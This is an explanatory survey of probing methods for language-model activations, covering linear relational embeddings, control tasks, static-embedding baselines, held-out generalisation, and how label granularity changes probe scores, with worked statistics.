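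LREs can also recover facts from a subject's activation when the model fails to state them. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that twice asserted a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time for the model to complete. GPT-J ranked the true answer first in only 2% of cases. The LRE for the relation, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first in 54% and in the top three in 71%.

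### Why faithfulness falls in later layers

LREs for the sport that an athlete plays worked well in GPT-J from layer 7 to layer 17, after which their faithfulness dropped steeply. Faithfulness for other relations also rose up to a certain layer and then fell. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the activation at the subject's last token is used both to describe the subject and to predict the next token. In "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the token after "Messi" is "plays", so the later layers may erase information about football to make room for that prediction.

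They tested this with prompts that listed only athletes and sports ("LeBron James basketball"), so the sport came directly after the name. With these prompts, faithfulness kept improving in the later layers, as their hypothesis predicts.

Another explanation fits both results. Attention may already have copied the sport to the end of the prompt, as it did with first letters in Gemma-2-2B. The derivative that the LRE depends on then shrinks towards zero, whether or not the information is still present at "Messi". When the sport directly follows the name, the model produces its answer at "Messi" itself, so the derivative stays large. Hernandez and colleagues similarly explain that their edits become less effective in later layers because earlier layers have already passed on the original subject.

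Training a probe could distinguish the two explanations, because the probe should fail at the same layers as the LRE only if the model erases the attribute. The steep fall alone is weak evidence about what the later layers contain.

### The number of possible answers

Hernandez and colleagues noticed that LREs did worst when the answers were names of people or companies. They suspect that these sets of answers are too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. Their 46 scores show a clear trend when grouped by the number of possible answers.

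| Possible answers | Relations | Mean chance | Mean faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 14 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 11 to 89 | 24 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| 90 or more | 8 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Guessing is easier when there are few possible answers, which explains only part of the difference. Landmarks allow a closer comparison because the subjects are of the same kind. Faithfulness is 0.56 when the answer is one of five continents and 0.36 when it is one of 91 countries.

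But the number of possible answers doesn't fully explain the differences in faithfulness. Past tenses have 76 possible answers and a faithfulness of 0.95, while Pokémon evolutions have only 44 and score 0.15. Comparatives and superlatives of adjectives also have dozens of answers and score above 0.9. In these linguistic relations the answer is another form of the subject, so the same change to the activation may work for every subject in a relation, whereas there is no such regular connection between a company and its CEO.

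The method may also be part of the cause. Eight examples can include most fruit colours, but at most eight of 91 countries. If the slopes at a few subjects mainly capture the differences among their own answers, the map will do badly on answers that were not among the examples. This would lower the score for large sets of answers even if the model encoded them linearly.

Rohweder and colleagues tested whether faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B correlates with a related measure, the average number of subjects that share an answer, which is high when there are few answers. They used 28 relations with named subjects, such as people and countries, and left out relations whose subjects are words or fruits. The correlation was 0.36 and not statistically significant (p = 0.064).

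### How often subject and answer occur together

Part of the variation has also been traced to the training text. Rohweder and colleagues report that Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found LREs to be more faithful for relations whose subjects and answers frequently appear in the same text. "France" and "Paris" often appear together, while most texts about a person don't name their father, which fits the scores for those relations.

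This is a correlation across relations, and frequent pairs also tend more than rare ones to involve famous subjects, whose names the model recognises easily, and facts it reliably gets right. A direct test would train two models on texts that differ only in how often certain pairs occur together. Rohweder and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gottesman and colleagues in which this frequency predicted whether a model acquired a fact but did not fully explain learning.

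The explanation probably does not carry over to colour and spelling. Because of reporting bias, the number of texts containing both "banana" and "yellow" is a poor guide to how clearly those texts connect the two. Words rarely appear beside their own first letters outside spelling exercises, yet trained probes recover first letters from GPT-J almost perfectly. Kaushal and Mahowald explain this by variation in how words are tokenised, which does not require words to appear beside their first letters.

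An answer's frequency alone does not seem to matter. Rohweder and colleagues estimated how likely OLMo-3-7B was to produce each answer token after ten generic openings, and this likelihood correlated with faithfulness at only −0.11.

### What the subject's name evokes

Rohweder and colleagues propose that an LRE works when the answer is already prominent in the subject's activation, before the prompt asks for it. To measure this prominence, they placed each subject in a neutral prompt ("France is known for") and used derivatives, as in an LRE, to list the tokens that the activation makes most likely. They checked how high the model's answer to the real question ranked in that list. A high rank for "Paris" would mean that the activation for France makes it likely even when the prompt doesn't mention capitals.

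Across the 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness. Accounting for both the number of subjects per answer and the frequency of answer tokens raised it to 0.78. One can therefore predict an LRE's faithfulness fairly well without using the relation. The correlation was positive in all seven models tested but varied a good deal, with a low of 0.43 in GPT-J.

The prediction fails for some of the most extreme relations. LREs for the gender of a first name do much better than predicted, because there are only two possible answers and people aren't known for the gender of their names. The same is true of LREs for a landmark's continent. LREs for fathers, mothers and CEOs do worse than predicted, even allowing for how rarely these answers appear.

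For a check that doesn't depend on derivatives, Rohweder and colleagues let OLMo-3-7B write freely about each subject and counted how often the right answer appeared. The country of a city appeared in 96% of the texts, a landmark's country in 56%, a country's capital in 29% and a person's father in 11%. These rates correlated moderately with the derivative-based lists (0.57 over 14 relations). But they are an imperfect guide to how faithful an attribute's LRE is, since capitals have one of the most faithful LREs and appeared in fewer than a third of the texts.

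Some low scores may occur because the model confuses the subject with something that shares part of its name. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top of the list included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which Rohweder and colleagues connect to Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi. For the star rho01 Cnc, the model favoured words about machining, since CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. In such cases the activation represents the wrong subject, so the score can be low even if the relation is perfectly linear.

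### Trained probes on similar facts

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, tested the same kinds of fact with an ordinary trained probe in five newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. For each relation, they trained a linear map from the activation at the subject's last token to the vector that the model's decoder uses for the first token of the true answer. They trained on 80% of the subjects, rather than only eight examples, and tested on the rest.

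The score is the mean reciprocal rank. A subject scores 1 if the map ranks the right token first in the whole vocabulary, 1/2 if it ranks it second, 1/3 if third, and so on. At the best layer, the averages over the five models were 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films. These scores compare the map's output with the true answer, so they include facts that the model may not know.

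A language model helped compile those facts, so Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata. This time they kept only facts that each model knew. In the three models they tested, the top-ranked token was right for 53 to 55% of subjects, compared with 14 to 18% for always giving the most common answer. They say the earlier work on LREs, which relied on derivatives from a few examples, found no linear encoding of the decoder's vectors. They credit their positive result to more data for each relation and a different training objective.

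The result for companies suggests that more of this information is linearly readable than LREs recover. It doesn't overturn the finding on CEOs, because 0.58 is an average over several relations, and some of them, such as a company's country or industry, would be much easier to recover.

Ravfogel and colleagues' probes did best roughly 50 to 80% of the way through the models, and at about 75% on T-REx. In GPT-J, by contrast, faithfulness for sports had collapsed after layer 17, about 60% of the way through. The comparison is indirect because the models and facts differ, but it favours the explanation that later layers stop reading the attribute at the subject's last token, rather than erasing it there.

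## Does a weaker fit mean that the model lacks the attribute?

A weak fit alone doesn't show that the model lacks the attribute. After one of Watkins and Bloom's edits to GPT-J's starting vectors, their probe directions were almost useless for finding first letters, but the model still usually named the right letter.

The same thing can happen with unedited vectors. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, predicted the populations of 249 countries and territories from Word2Vec, a set of static word embeddings. For each probe they trained a control on randomly shuffled populations, then measured how far the real probe reduced the control's error:

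$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the probe}}{\text{error of the control}}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one no better than its control. When predicting population from the same vectors, a linear probe scored −0.24 and a small neural network 0.62, so the linear probe missed a lot of information. A different linear probe might have found it, because Liétard and colleagues didn't tune the penalty. They also measured squared error in numbers of people, so a few very populous countries dominate the score.

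### Five causes of a weak fit

Ignorance on the model's part is only one of the common causes, and each cause has its own test.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the fact | Ask the model, and score the probe separately on items it gets right and wrong | The probe does well only on the items the model gets right |
| The labels are noisy | Have several people label the same items | People disagree with each other about as much as the probe disagrees with the labels |
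| There are too few items | Compute a confidence interval, and retrain the probe on half the items | The interval is wide, or the score is still rising as training items increase |
| The format is nonlinear | Train a nonlinear probe on the same activations | The nonlinear probe does clearly better on held-out items |
| The layer or token is wrong | Probe every layer and several tokens, and choose between them with validation items | Another layer or token gives a much higher score |

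Asking a model questions is an imperfect test of what information it encodes. GPT-J, for example, did badly on yes-or-no questions about letters, even though probes could recover those letters from the model. A wrong answer is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks the information than a right answer is that the model has it.

Noisy labels limit the score that even a perfect probe can reach. If 40% of the variance in a set of colour labels comes from disagreement about which shade a name means, the highest possible R² is 0.6. Garg calls this limit the ceiling. It takes the place of a perfect score in the share of the gap above the floor that a probe covers:

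$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg showed why the ceiling matters, using small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. Each study came with a known sampling error, but the true effects also varied between studies by a hidden amount, which the model had to infer to weight the studies correctly. The probe predicted the logarithm of the studies' total weight. On new data with larger sampling errors, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the data contained less information about the hidden amount. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of the gap between floor and ceiling that the probe covered therefore rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower R² was not evidence of a worse representation.

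Researchers can calculate a ceiling exactly only when they generate the data themselves. The ceiling for colour names is unknown but probably well below 1. The ceiling for letters is 1, because nobody disputes how a word is spelt. Noisy labels could therefore explain a weak fit for colour but not for spelling.

### Four fruits out of six

Suppose that a colour probe gets 4 of 6 held-out fruits right, an accuracy of 67%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs between two values of the true accuracy *p*. At the lower value, the probability of getting 4 or more right is 2.5%. At the upper value, the probability of getting 4 or fewer right is 2.5%:

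$$\sum_{k=4}^{6}\binom{6}{k}p^k(1-p)^{6-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{6}{k}p^k(1-p)^{6-k} = 0.025$$

The solutions are about 0.22 and 0.96. The interval narrows slowly as the number of fruits grows:

| Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 67% | 22% to 96% |
| 40 of 60 | 67% | 53% to 78% |
| 400 of 600 | 67% | 63% to 70% |

With six fruits, the probe could be little better than guessing or nearly perfect. Six items are also too few to compare two attributes reliably. Even if a probe for a second attribute got all six right, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.45, which wouldn't be good evidence that the second attribute fits better. The LRE scores for fruit colours, which come from 10 to 12 fruits per draw, have much the same problem.

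A small dataset also makes the probe itself worse. To separate this effect from a real difference between attributes, one could cut the place dataset down to the size of the colour dataset and retrain the latitude probe.

### The same information in another format

Othello-GPT, a small network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, gives the clearest example of a format problem. In Garg's reanalysis, a linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty reached an accuracy of 0.74. This was below the floor of 0.80, the accuracy you would get by knowing who placed each disc and ignoring all later flips. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from one player's viewpoint, a linear probe reached 0.99, and the floor barely changed (0.81).

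Both sets of labels describe the same board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. The weak fit came from the form of the labels, not from missing information. Results from a nonlinear probe suggested this, because it covered 45% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score even with the black and white labels.

How linear an attribute looks can also depend on the model. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) probed for city locations in DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, both with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Nonlinear probes consistently did better than linear ones, especially in GPT-Neo, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had found that they did little or no better in Llama-2. Chen and colleagues also averaged the activations over all tokens in the prompt instead of reading the last token of the name, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, so the choice of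 models may not fully explain the different results.

### Why a strong fit is ambiguous too

A strong fit alone doesn't show that the model has the attribute either, because the probe may have learned the task rather than found the answer in the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can learn in this way. Its probes labelled words with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, so every "ran" might be labelled a plural noun. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and remembering its label.

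The last column gives selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies:

| Probe | Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on random labels. Its real-task score is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Layer 1 gives slightly better accuracy than layer 2, perhaps because it makes each word's identity easier to read, but its selectivity is lower. The untrained network, which processed ELMo's word vectors but had learned nothing about context, came within a point of layer 1's accuracy.

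Control tasks are less informative for places and colours. The ELMo probes could learn random labels because the same words appeared in both the training and test sets. But if each city gets a random number and the test cities are all new, no probe can predict the numbers, however flexible it is. Xu and Chung's negative scores on shuffled colours make an error in the test procedure less likely but don't show what the real probe relied on.

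A more useful control tests for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at early positions, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. To rule this out, the study shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control. An equivalent test for geography would shuffle coordinates among places in the same country. A probe that detects only the country should do about as well on the shuffled coordinates as on the real ones.

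The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the underlying assumption that a representation lacks the information needed to predict random labels. A representation that identifies each word contains that information, provided that the probe can attach a label to each word. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, even though other tests in the paper suggested that the probe learned little by itself.

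A probe sometimes scores well because the input text itself reveals the attribute. Garg reanalysed probes that recover a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier given only short runs of text from the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the high scores can't show whether the model represents them internally.

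### Presence and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, challenge the idea that probes can show whether information is present at all. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much knowing the representation *R* reduces uncertainty about an attribute *T*:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

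*H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Processing a sentence *S* can't add information to it, so the representation contains no more information about *T* than the sentence does. If every sentence also produces different activations, one could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence. The two then contain exactly the same information:

$$I(T;R) = I(T;S)$$

If "banana" has an activation unlike that of any other word, a lookup table can return "yellow" for it. In this sense the activation contains the colour, but so does the word's spelling. An attribute is truly absent only if items with different values of it share an activation. This happens at layer 0, where all names ending in the token "nea" have the same last-token vector. Once later layers give different names different activations, a weak fit can show only that the attribute is hard to extract with a particular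 kind of probe and a particular number of examples.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure how much information a representation contains should use the best probe available, however complex. They also object to selectivity because it penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They suggest that future work should measure ease of extraction instead, but don't define it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. Sending the labels takes more bits when the attribute requires many examples or a complicated probe to learn, even if the final accuracy is high.

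The argument about presence is correct under its assumptions, but linear probes are still useful. A lookup table can't return the colour of a fruit it hasn't stored. If a linear probe can predict the colour of fruits it wasn't trained on, the activations for yellow fruits must have something in common that is harder to find in the letters of their names. Later layers of the model can also do only limited computation on an activation, so information in a simple format is probably easier for them to use.

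### What static vectors recover

If extraction is what matters, it makes sense to compare the model with a simpler representation of the same items. Barenholtz did this for the places and historical figures from Gurnee and Tegmark's study, using linear probes throughout. The word-average rows below use the mean of the static vectors for the words in a name. The entity row uses Wikipedia2Vec, which also gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, trained on the article's links and the words around them. London in England and London in Ontario therefore have different entity vectors, even though their names share a word.

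| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, word average | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, word average | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, word average | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
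| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The scores cover the easier items, the 5,984 held-out places and 4,707 held-out figures that have an entity vector. For places without one, Llama-2-7B's R² for latitude was only 0.70, but GloVe's also fell, from 0.48 to 0.34. When every representation does worse on the same items, the cause is more likely to be the items than a gap in one model's knowledge.

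Entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B on year of death, even though they don't process the name. Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy can't distinguish a representation of the world from fixed associations between words and entities. That conclusion doesn't extend to the errors in kilometres, because Pythia's typical error is less than half that of the entity vectors, even with about the same R². R² is based on squared errors, so some very large errors must offset Pythia's better typical predictions.

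Liétard and colleagues had already found that static vectors can do well. On 3,527 cities, a linear probe on Word2Vec reduced the error in location by 0.50 relative to its control, compared with 0.36 for GPT-2 and 0.56 for the larger version of BERT. For city populations, Word2Vec had the best linear score of all the models they tested, at 0.63.

Barenholtz also tested attributes unrelated to geography, such as whether a sentence describes pain. The score is AUC, the probability that a random sentence about pain ranks above a random control sentence, so guessing scores 0.5. Averaged word vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88, compared with published results of 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. The word vectors were worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), while the language models reportedly separated them in every case. For stories that avoided naming a character's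 emotion, word vectors picked the right one of 12 emotions 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

Static vectors thus raise the standard for a strong fit on attributes other than geography too. On colour names, for example, GloVe ties with Mistral-7B. Such results show that a probe can succeed without any processing of context, but they don't show that a model lacks the attribute.

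### What the transformers add

The transformers still have an advantage. Llama-2-7B beats the entity vectors on coordinates by 0.11 in R² (95% interval 0.07 to 0.24), and its median error is less than a third of theirs. The comparison also favours the entity vectors, because they come with the right place or person already identified, whereas Llama has to infer this from the name, and because they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Barenholtz acknowledges both points and doesn't claim that language models lack a world model.

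Barenholtz tested how much Llama's activations share with static word vectors by removing everything from the activations that a linear map could predict from the vectors. The probe's R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for coordinates, and from 0.78 to about 0.3 for year of death. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions barely changed R². Most of what the probe uses therefore overlaps with word associations, but some useful information does not. Much of Llama's lead over the word vectors comes from getting the country or century right rather than from more precise placement within it.

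This comparison does not cover causal evidence, because a static vector has no behaviour to change. Chen and colleagues changed the activation at the last token of a city's name in layer 12 of GPT-Neo, then had the model complete a sentence about which country the city is in. Moving the activation so that the location probe's prediction came closer to the true location raised accuracy by only 0.0018. Moving it the other way lowered accuracy by 0.496, to almost zero.

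Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already near its best. The large loss is harder to interpret, because moving the activation eighty steps away from the right location might damage it in ways unrelated to geography. Random noise made no difference in a related test with a separate country classifier, which counts against this explanation, but they don't report the same control for the sentence completions. In another test with that classifier, moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires made South American countries more likely and Asian ones less likely, though not by enough to change the answer. The direction of this change is good evidence that the location information has some effect, but the change is too small to suggest that the model depends heavily on it.

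### Three meanings of "probing generalises"

Researchers may say that probing generalises when a probe works on new items, when it works on a whole group left out of its training data, or when the method works for other attributes. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Probes for places and dates work on new items, but this is the easiest test. If the training set contains many French towns, the probe can place a new one by detecting that it is French. A harder test is to hold out the whole group. Barenholtz held out each of five continents in turn, and did the same with five periods containing equal numbers of historical figures. The table compares R² on these groups with R² on random splits of the same items. The transformer results are from layer 19.

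| Target | Held out | GloVe | Word2Vec | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude | Random items | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Latitude | A continent | −0.52 | −0.40 | −0.31 | −0.22 |
| Longitude | Random items | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Longitude | A continent | −0.89 | −0.94 | −0.74 | −0.64 |
| Year of death | Random items | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Year of death | A period | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

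When a continent is left out of the training set, every representation does worse than predicting the mean. Entity vectors score −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude. Results were much better when Gurnee and Tegmark left out single countries, with predictions usually falling in the right direction. A missing continent has few or no neighbours in the training set, unlike a missing country.

Some of these failures are weak evidence about the model. With the Americas held out, Llama's median error in longitude was 152 degrees, but the probe was trained on almost no examples from that side of the world and had to extrapolate. Latitude and longitude may also be unsuitable targets for this test. If a model represented places on a globe, they would be curved functions of position, and a linear probe fitted to four continents could make large errors on the fifth. A negative R² is therefore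 evidence against a flat map in degrees that a linear probe can extend, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of map.

Holding out periods shows the effect of extrapolation more clearly. Llama's median error was 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest. For the middle three it was 133, 108 and 97 years, close to the 101 years on random splits. But these three periods are 213 to 234 years long. If deaths were spread evenly, a probe that put everyone at one edge of the missing period would have a median error of about 107 to 117 years. The probe evidently finds roughly the right part of the timeline, but these errors don't show that it can order people within the missing period.

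Probes generalise more easily to other groups. Gurnee and Tegmark trained a probe on all but one type of entity, then tested it on the type left out. For world places in the 7B model, the proximity error rose only from 0.120 to 0.151. It rose more for songs, films and books, from 0.224 to 0.305. Their rank correlation remained high, which suggests that the probe kept them roughly in order but shifted their dates.

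Probes that predict whether a statement is true can transfer further. In published results that Garg reanalysed, probes trained on number comparisons reached an accuracy of 0.97 on statements about Spanish–English translations. A classifier that used only the wording scored 0.49, no better than guessing. Linear probes can therefore generalise to a very different group, so their failure on continents does not reflect a general limit of the method.

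The third meaning concerns attributes such as colour and spelling. So far, the weaker colour and letter results are not evidence against the method or against linear representation, the idea that models encode attributes along directions in their activations. The modest R² for colour names may be due to the choice of layer, the labels and the sample size, and linear probes do very well on warm and cool colours and on the first letters of single tokens. Names of several tokens have not been tested.

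If a nonlinear probe succeeded on held-out items where well-tuned linear probes failed at every layer and token, that would be evidence against linear representation. Li and Subramani's results on word identity in later layers point that way, but their linear probes did well in the early layers and predicted whole words rather than letters. It would count against linear probing as a method if a probe failed to find a direction that the model demonstrably uses. A low score isn't enough to establish such a failure. Heinzerling and Inui's probe fit elevation poorly, yet editing the activations along one of its directions changed the model's answers very consistently.

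## How does the choice of categories change a probe's score?

Labelling the same activations differently can raise or lower a probe's score. Colour labels can be as broad as "warm" or as narrow as "orange". A location can be labelled with its latitude and longitude or with three-dimensional coordinates on a globe, and an Othello disc can be labelled by its colour ("black") or its owner ("mine"). Each of these choices affects the score, and some also affect whether the attribute looks linear.

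### Eleven colours or three

In an invented example, a linear probe assigns one of eleven colours to each of 100 held-out objects and gets 55 right. It predicts each colour exactly as often as that colour occurs, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Broad class | Colours and number of objects | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | brown 20, red 15, yellow 10, orange 8, pink 5 | 58 |
| Cool | green 16, blue 6, purple 4 | 26 |
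| Neutral | white 7, black 5, grey 4 | 16 |

In 20 of the 45 errors, the probe predicts another colour from the same broad class, such as red instead of orange. Merging the eleven colours into the three broad classes makes those 20 answers correct and raises accuracy from 55% to 75%, although the probe's predictions are the same.

Guessing also becomes easier. Always answering "brown" is right for 20% of the objects, while always answering "warm" is right for 58%. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) writes as

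$$\text{kappa} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Chance is the accuracy expected if a probe's predictions were unrelated to the true labels. It equals the sum, over all classes, of each class's share of the objects times its share of the predictions.

| | Eleven colours | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Majority-class baseline | 0.20 | 0.58 |
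| Share of the gap above that baseline | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Chance | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.56 |

The broad classes score higher on accuracy and kappa, but slightly lower on the share of the gap above the majority-class baseline that the probe closes. The same predictions get two different kappas here because kappa corrects for lucky guesses but not for how large a mistake has to be before it counts as one. With three classes, for example, calling an orange object red doesn't count as a mistake. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) is therefore only partly right that kappa makes different classification problems comparable by removing the effect of the number of classes and their sizes.

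*Accuracy Measures for the Comparison of Classifiers* (2012) is more sceptical about correcting for chance. It points out that lucky guesses depend on how a classifier works, so a proper correction would need a separate model of guessing for each classifier. It also argues that corrections based only on the true class sizes are of little use, because they can't change the ranking of classifiers on the same data. This second objection matters less when comparing colour with another attribute, because the class sizes then differ and the correction can change which attribute scores higher.

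### The same comments with 28, 7 and 4 labels

Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, made this comparison with real data. They used 36,308 Reddit comments, each with one of 28 labels (27 emotions and "neutral"). They also grouped the labels into seven families and into four classes (positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral). They trained linear probes on the activation at the end of a prompt asking for the comment's emotion, using seven models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters each.

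The score is macro F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores. The last column is the macro F1 for always answering "neutral", calculated from the 12,823 neutral comments.

| Number of labels | Lowest of seven models | Highest of seven models | Always "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.13 |

The comments and activations are the same in every row, so the rise comes from the labels, and it is too large for easier guessing to explain. A more likely reason is that related emotions have similar activations. When Iyer and colleagues grouped the activations into 28 clusters without using the labels, two comments with different emotions from the same family fell in the same cluster 1.7 to 2.2 times as often as two comments from different families. Merging the labels within a family therefore turns many of the probe's most likely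 errors into correct answers.

Narrow classes also have fewer examples. Only 39 comments express grief and 51 express pride, but macro F1 weights each of these classes as heavily as "neutral". More comments expressing grief might raise the 28-label score even if the language models stayed the same.

The model with the highest score also changes with the set of labels. Llama-3.2-3B scores highest with 28 labels and with seven, but Qwen2.5-7B scores highest with four. The margins are at most 0.012, so this may be noise, but it is a reason not to rank models by a probe score on a single set of categories.

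The narrowest categories treat each token as its own class. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in a text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. By the last step, linear probes identified a token's broad type of meaning 62.3% of the time but the exact token only 15.5% of the time. The token probe had about 3,400 classes, and it almost always failed on the third of test items whose classes had no training examples. The paper therefore concludes that broad labels are easier to recover than exact tokens, but doesn't use the gap to measure how much easier.

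Comparisons between datasets are harder to interpret. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025), probes for text genre reached an F1 of 0.98 on one dataset and 0.71 on another with more genres. The paper gives two possible explanations: the second dataset has more classes, and its genres may resemble each other more. Iyer and colleagues avoided this problem by relabelling the same comments.

### How much of latitude is country?

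Category width also matters for numerical targets. A latitude probe has no classes, but places belong to countries, and places in one country tend to have similar latitudes. The between-group share of variance, η² (eta squared), measures how much of the spread lies between groups:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{y}_g - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here *n_g* is the number of items in group *g*, *ȳ_g* is the group's mean and *ȳ* is the overall mean. η² is 1 if the items within each group all have the same value, and 0 if all groups have the same mean.

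The five cities from the earlier R² example show how large this share can be. Nairobi and Cairo have a mean latitude of 14.5 degrees, and Rome, Paris and Oslo have a mean of 50.3. The top of the fraction is 1,541 and the bottom is 2,186, so η² is 0.70. Predicting the continent's mean latitude for every city would therefore give an R² of 0.70.

Gurnee and Tegmark described what this could mean for their world map. Suppose that the model has a separate direction for each country, active only for places in that country. A linear probe could then multiply each direction by the latitude of its country and add up the results:

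$$\text{predicted latitude} = \sum_c \text{latitude}_c \times \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the place is in country } c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a model represented only which country each place is in, a linear probe trained to predict coordinates would put every place at the centre of its country. The result would look like a world map, but the probe would have learned the countries' positions from its training labels.

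Barenholtz calculated how well a probe could score on the same places if it recovered only each place's country. Countries account for 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% of the variance in longitude. Predicting each held-out place from the mean coordinates of its country gives an R² of 0.96 to 0.97, higher than the probes on Llama-2-7B (0.88) and Llama-2-70B (0.91). For historical figures, centuries account for 99.6% of the variance in year of death. Three eras (before AD 500, from 500 to 1400, and after 1400) account for 80%, slightly more than the 78% that the Llama-2-7B probe explains. A probe can therefore get a high R² on these datasets without ordering places within a country or people within a century.

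Barenholtz then measured that ordering by subtracting each group's mean from both the true values and the predictions, and correlating the remainders. A predictor that uses only group membership scores 0 on this measure.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries | R², year of death | Correlation within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
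| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Group mean | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

All the correlations are low. The predictions' variation within groups is so inaccurate that removing it improves the score. When Barenholtz replaced each Llama-2-7B prediction with the average prediction for the item's true group, R² rose to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for year of death. Barenholtz therefore attributes most of the language models' lead over static embeddings to sorting items into broad groups.

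For centuries, though, the low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Llama-2-7B's median error was 95 years, and a probe with errors that large can hardly order people who died within 100 years of each other. A rough calculation shows what to expect if a probe reads a real timeline or map, but with random errors that are equally large everywhere and unrelated from one item to the next:

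$$r_{\text{within}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{R^2(1-\eta^2)}{R^2(1-\eta^2) + (1 - R^2)}}$$

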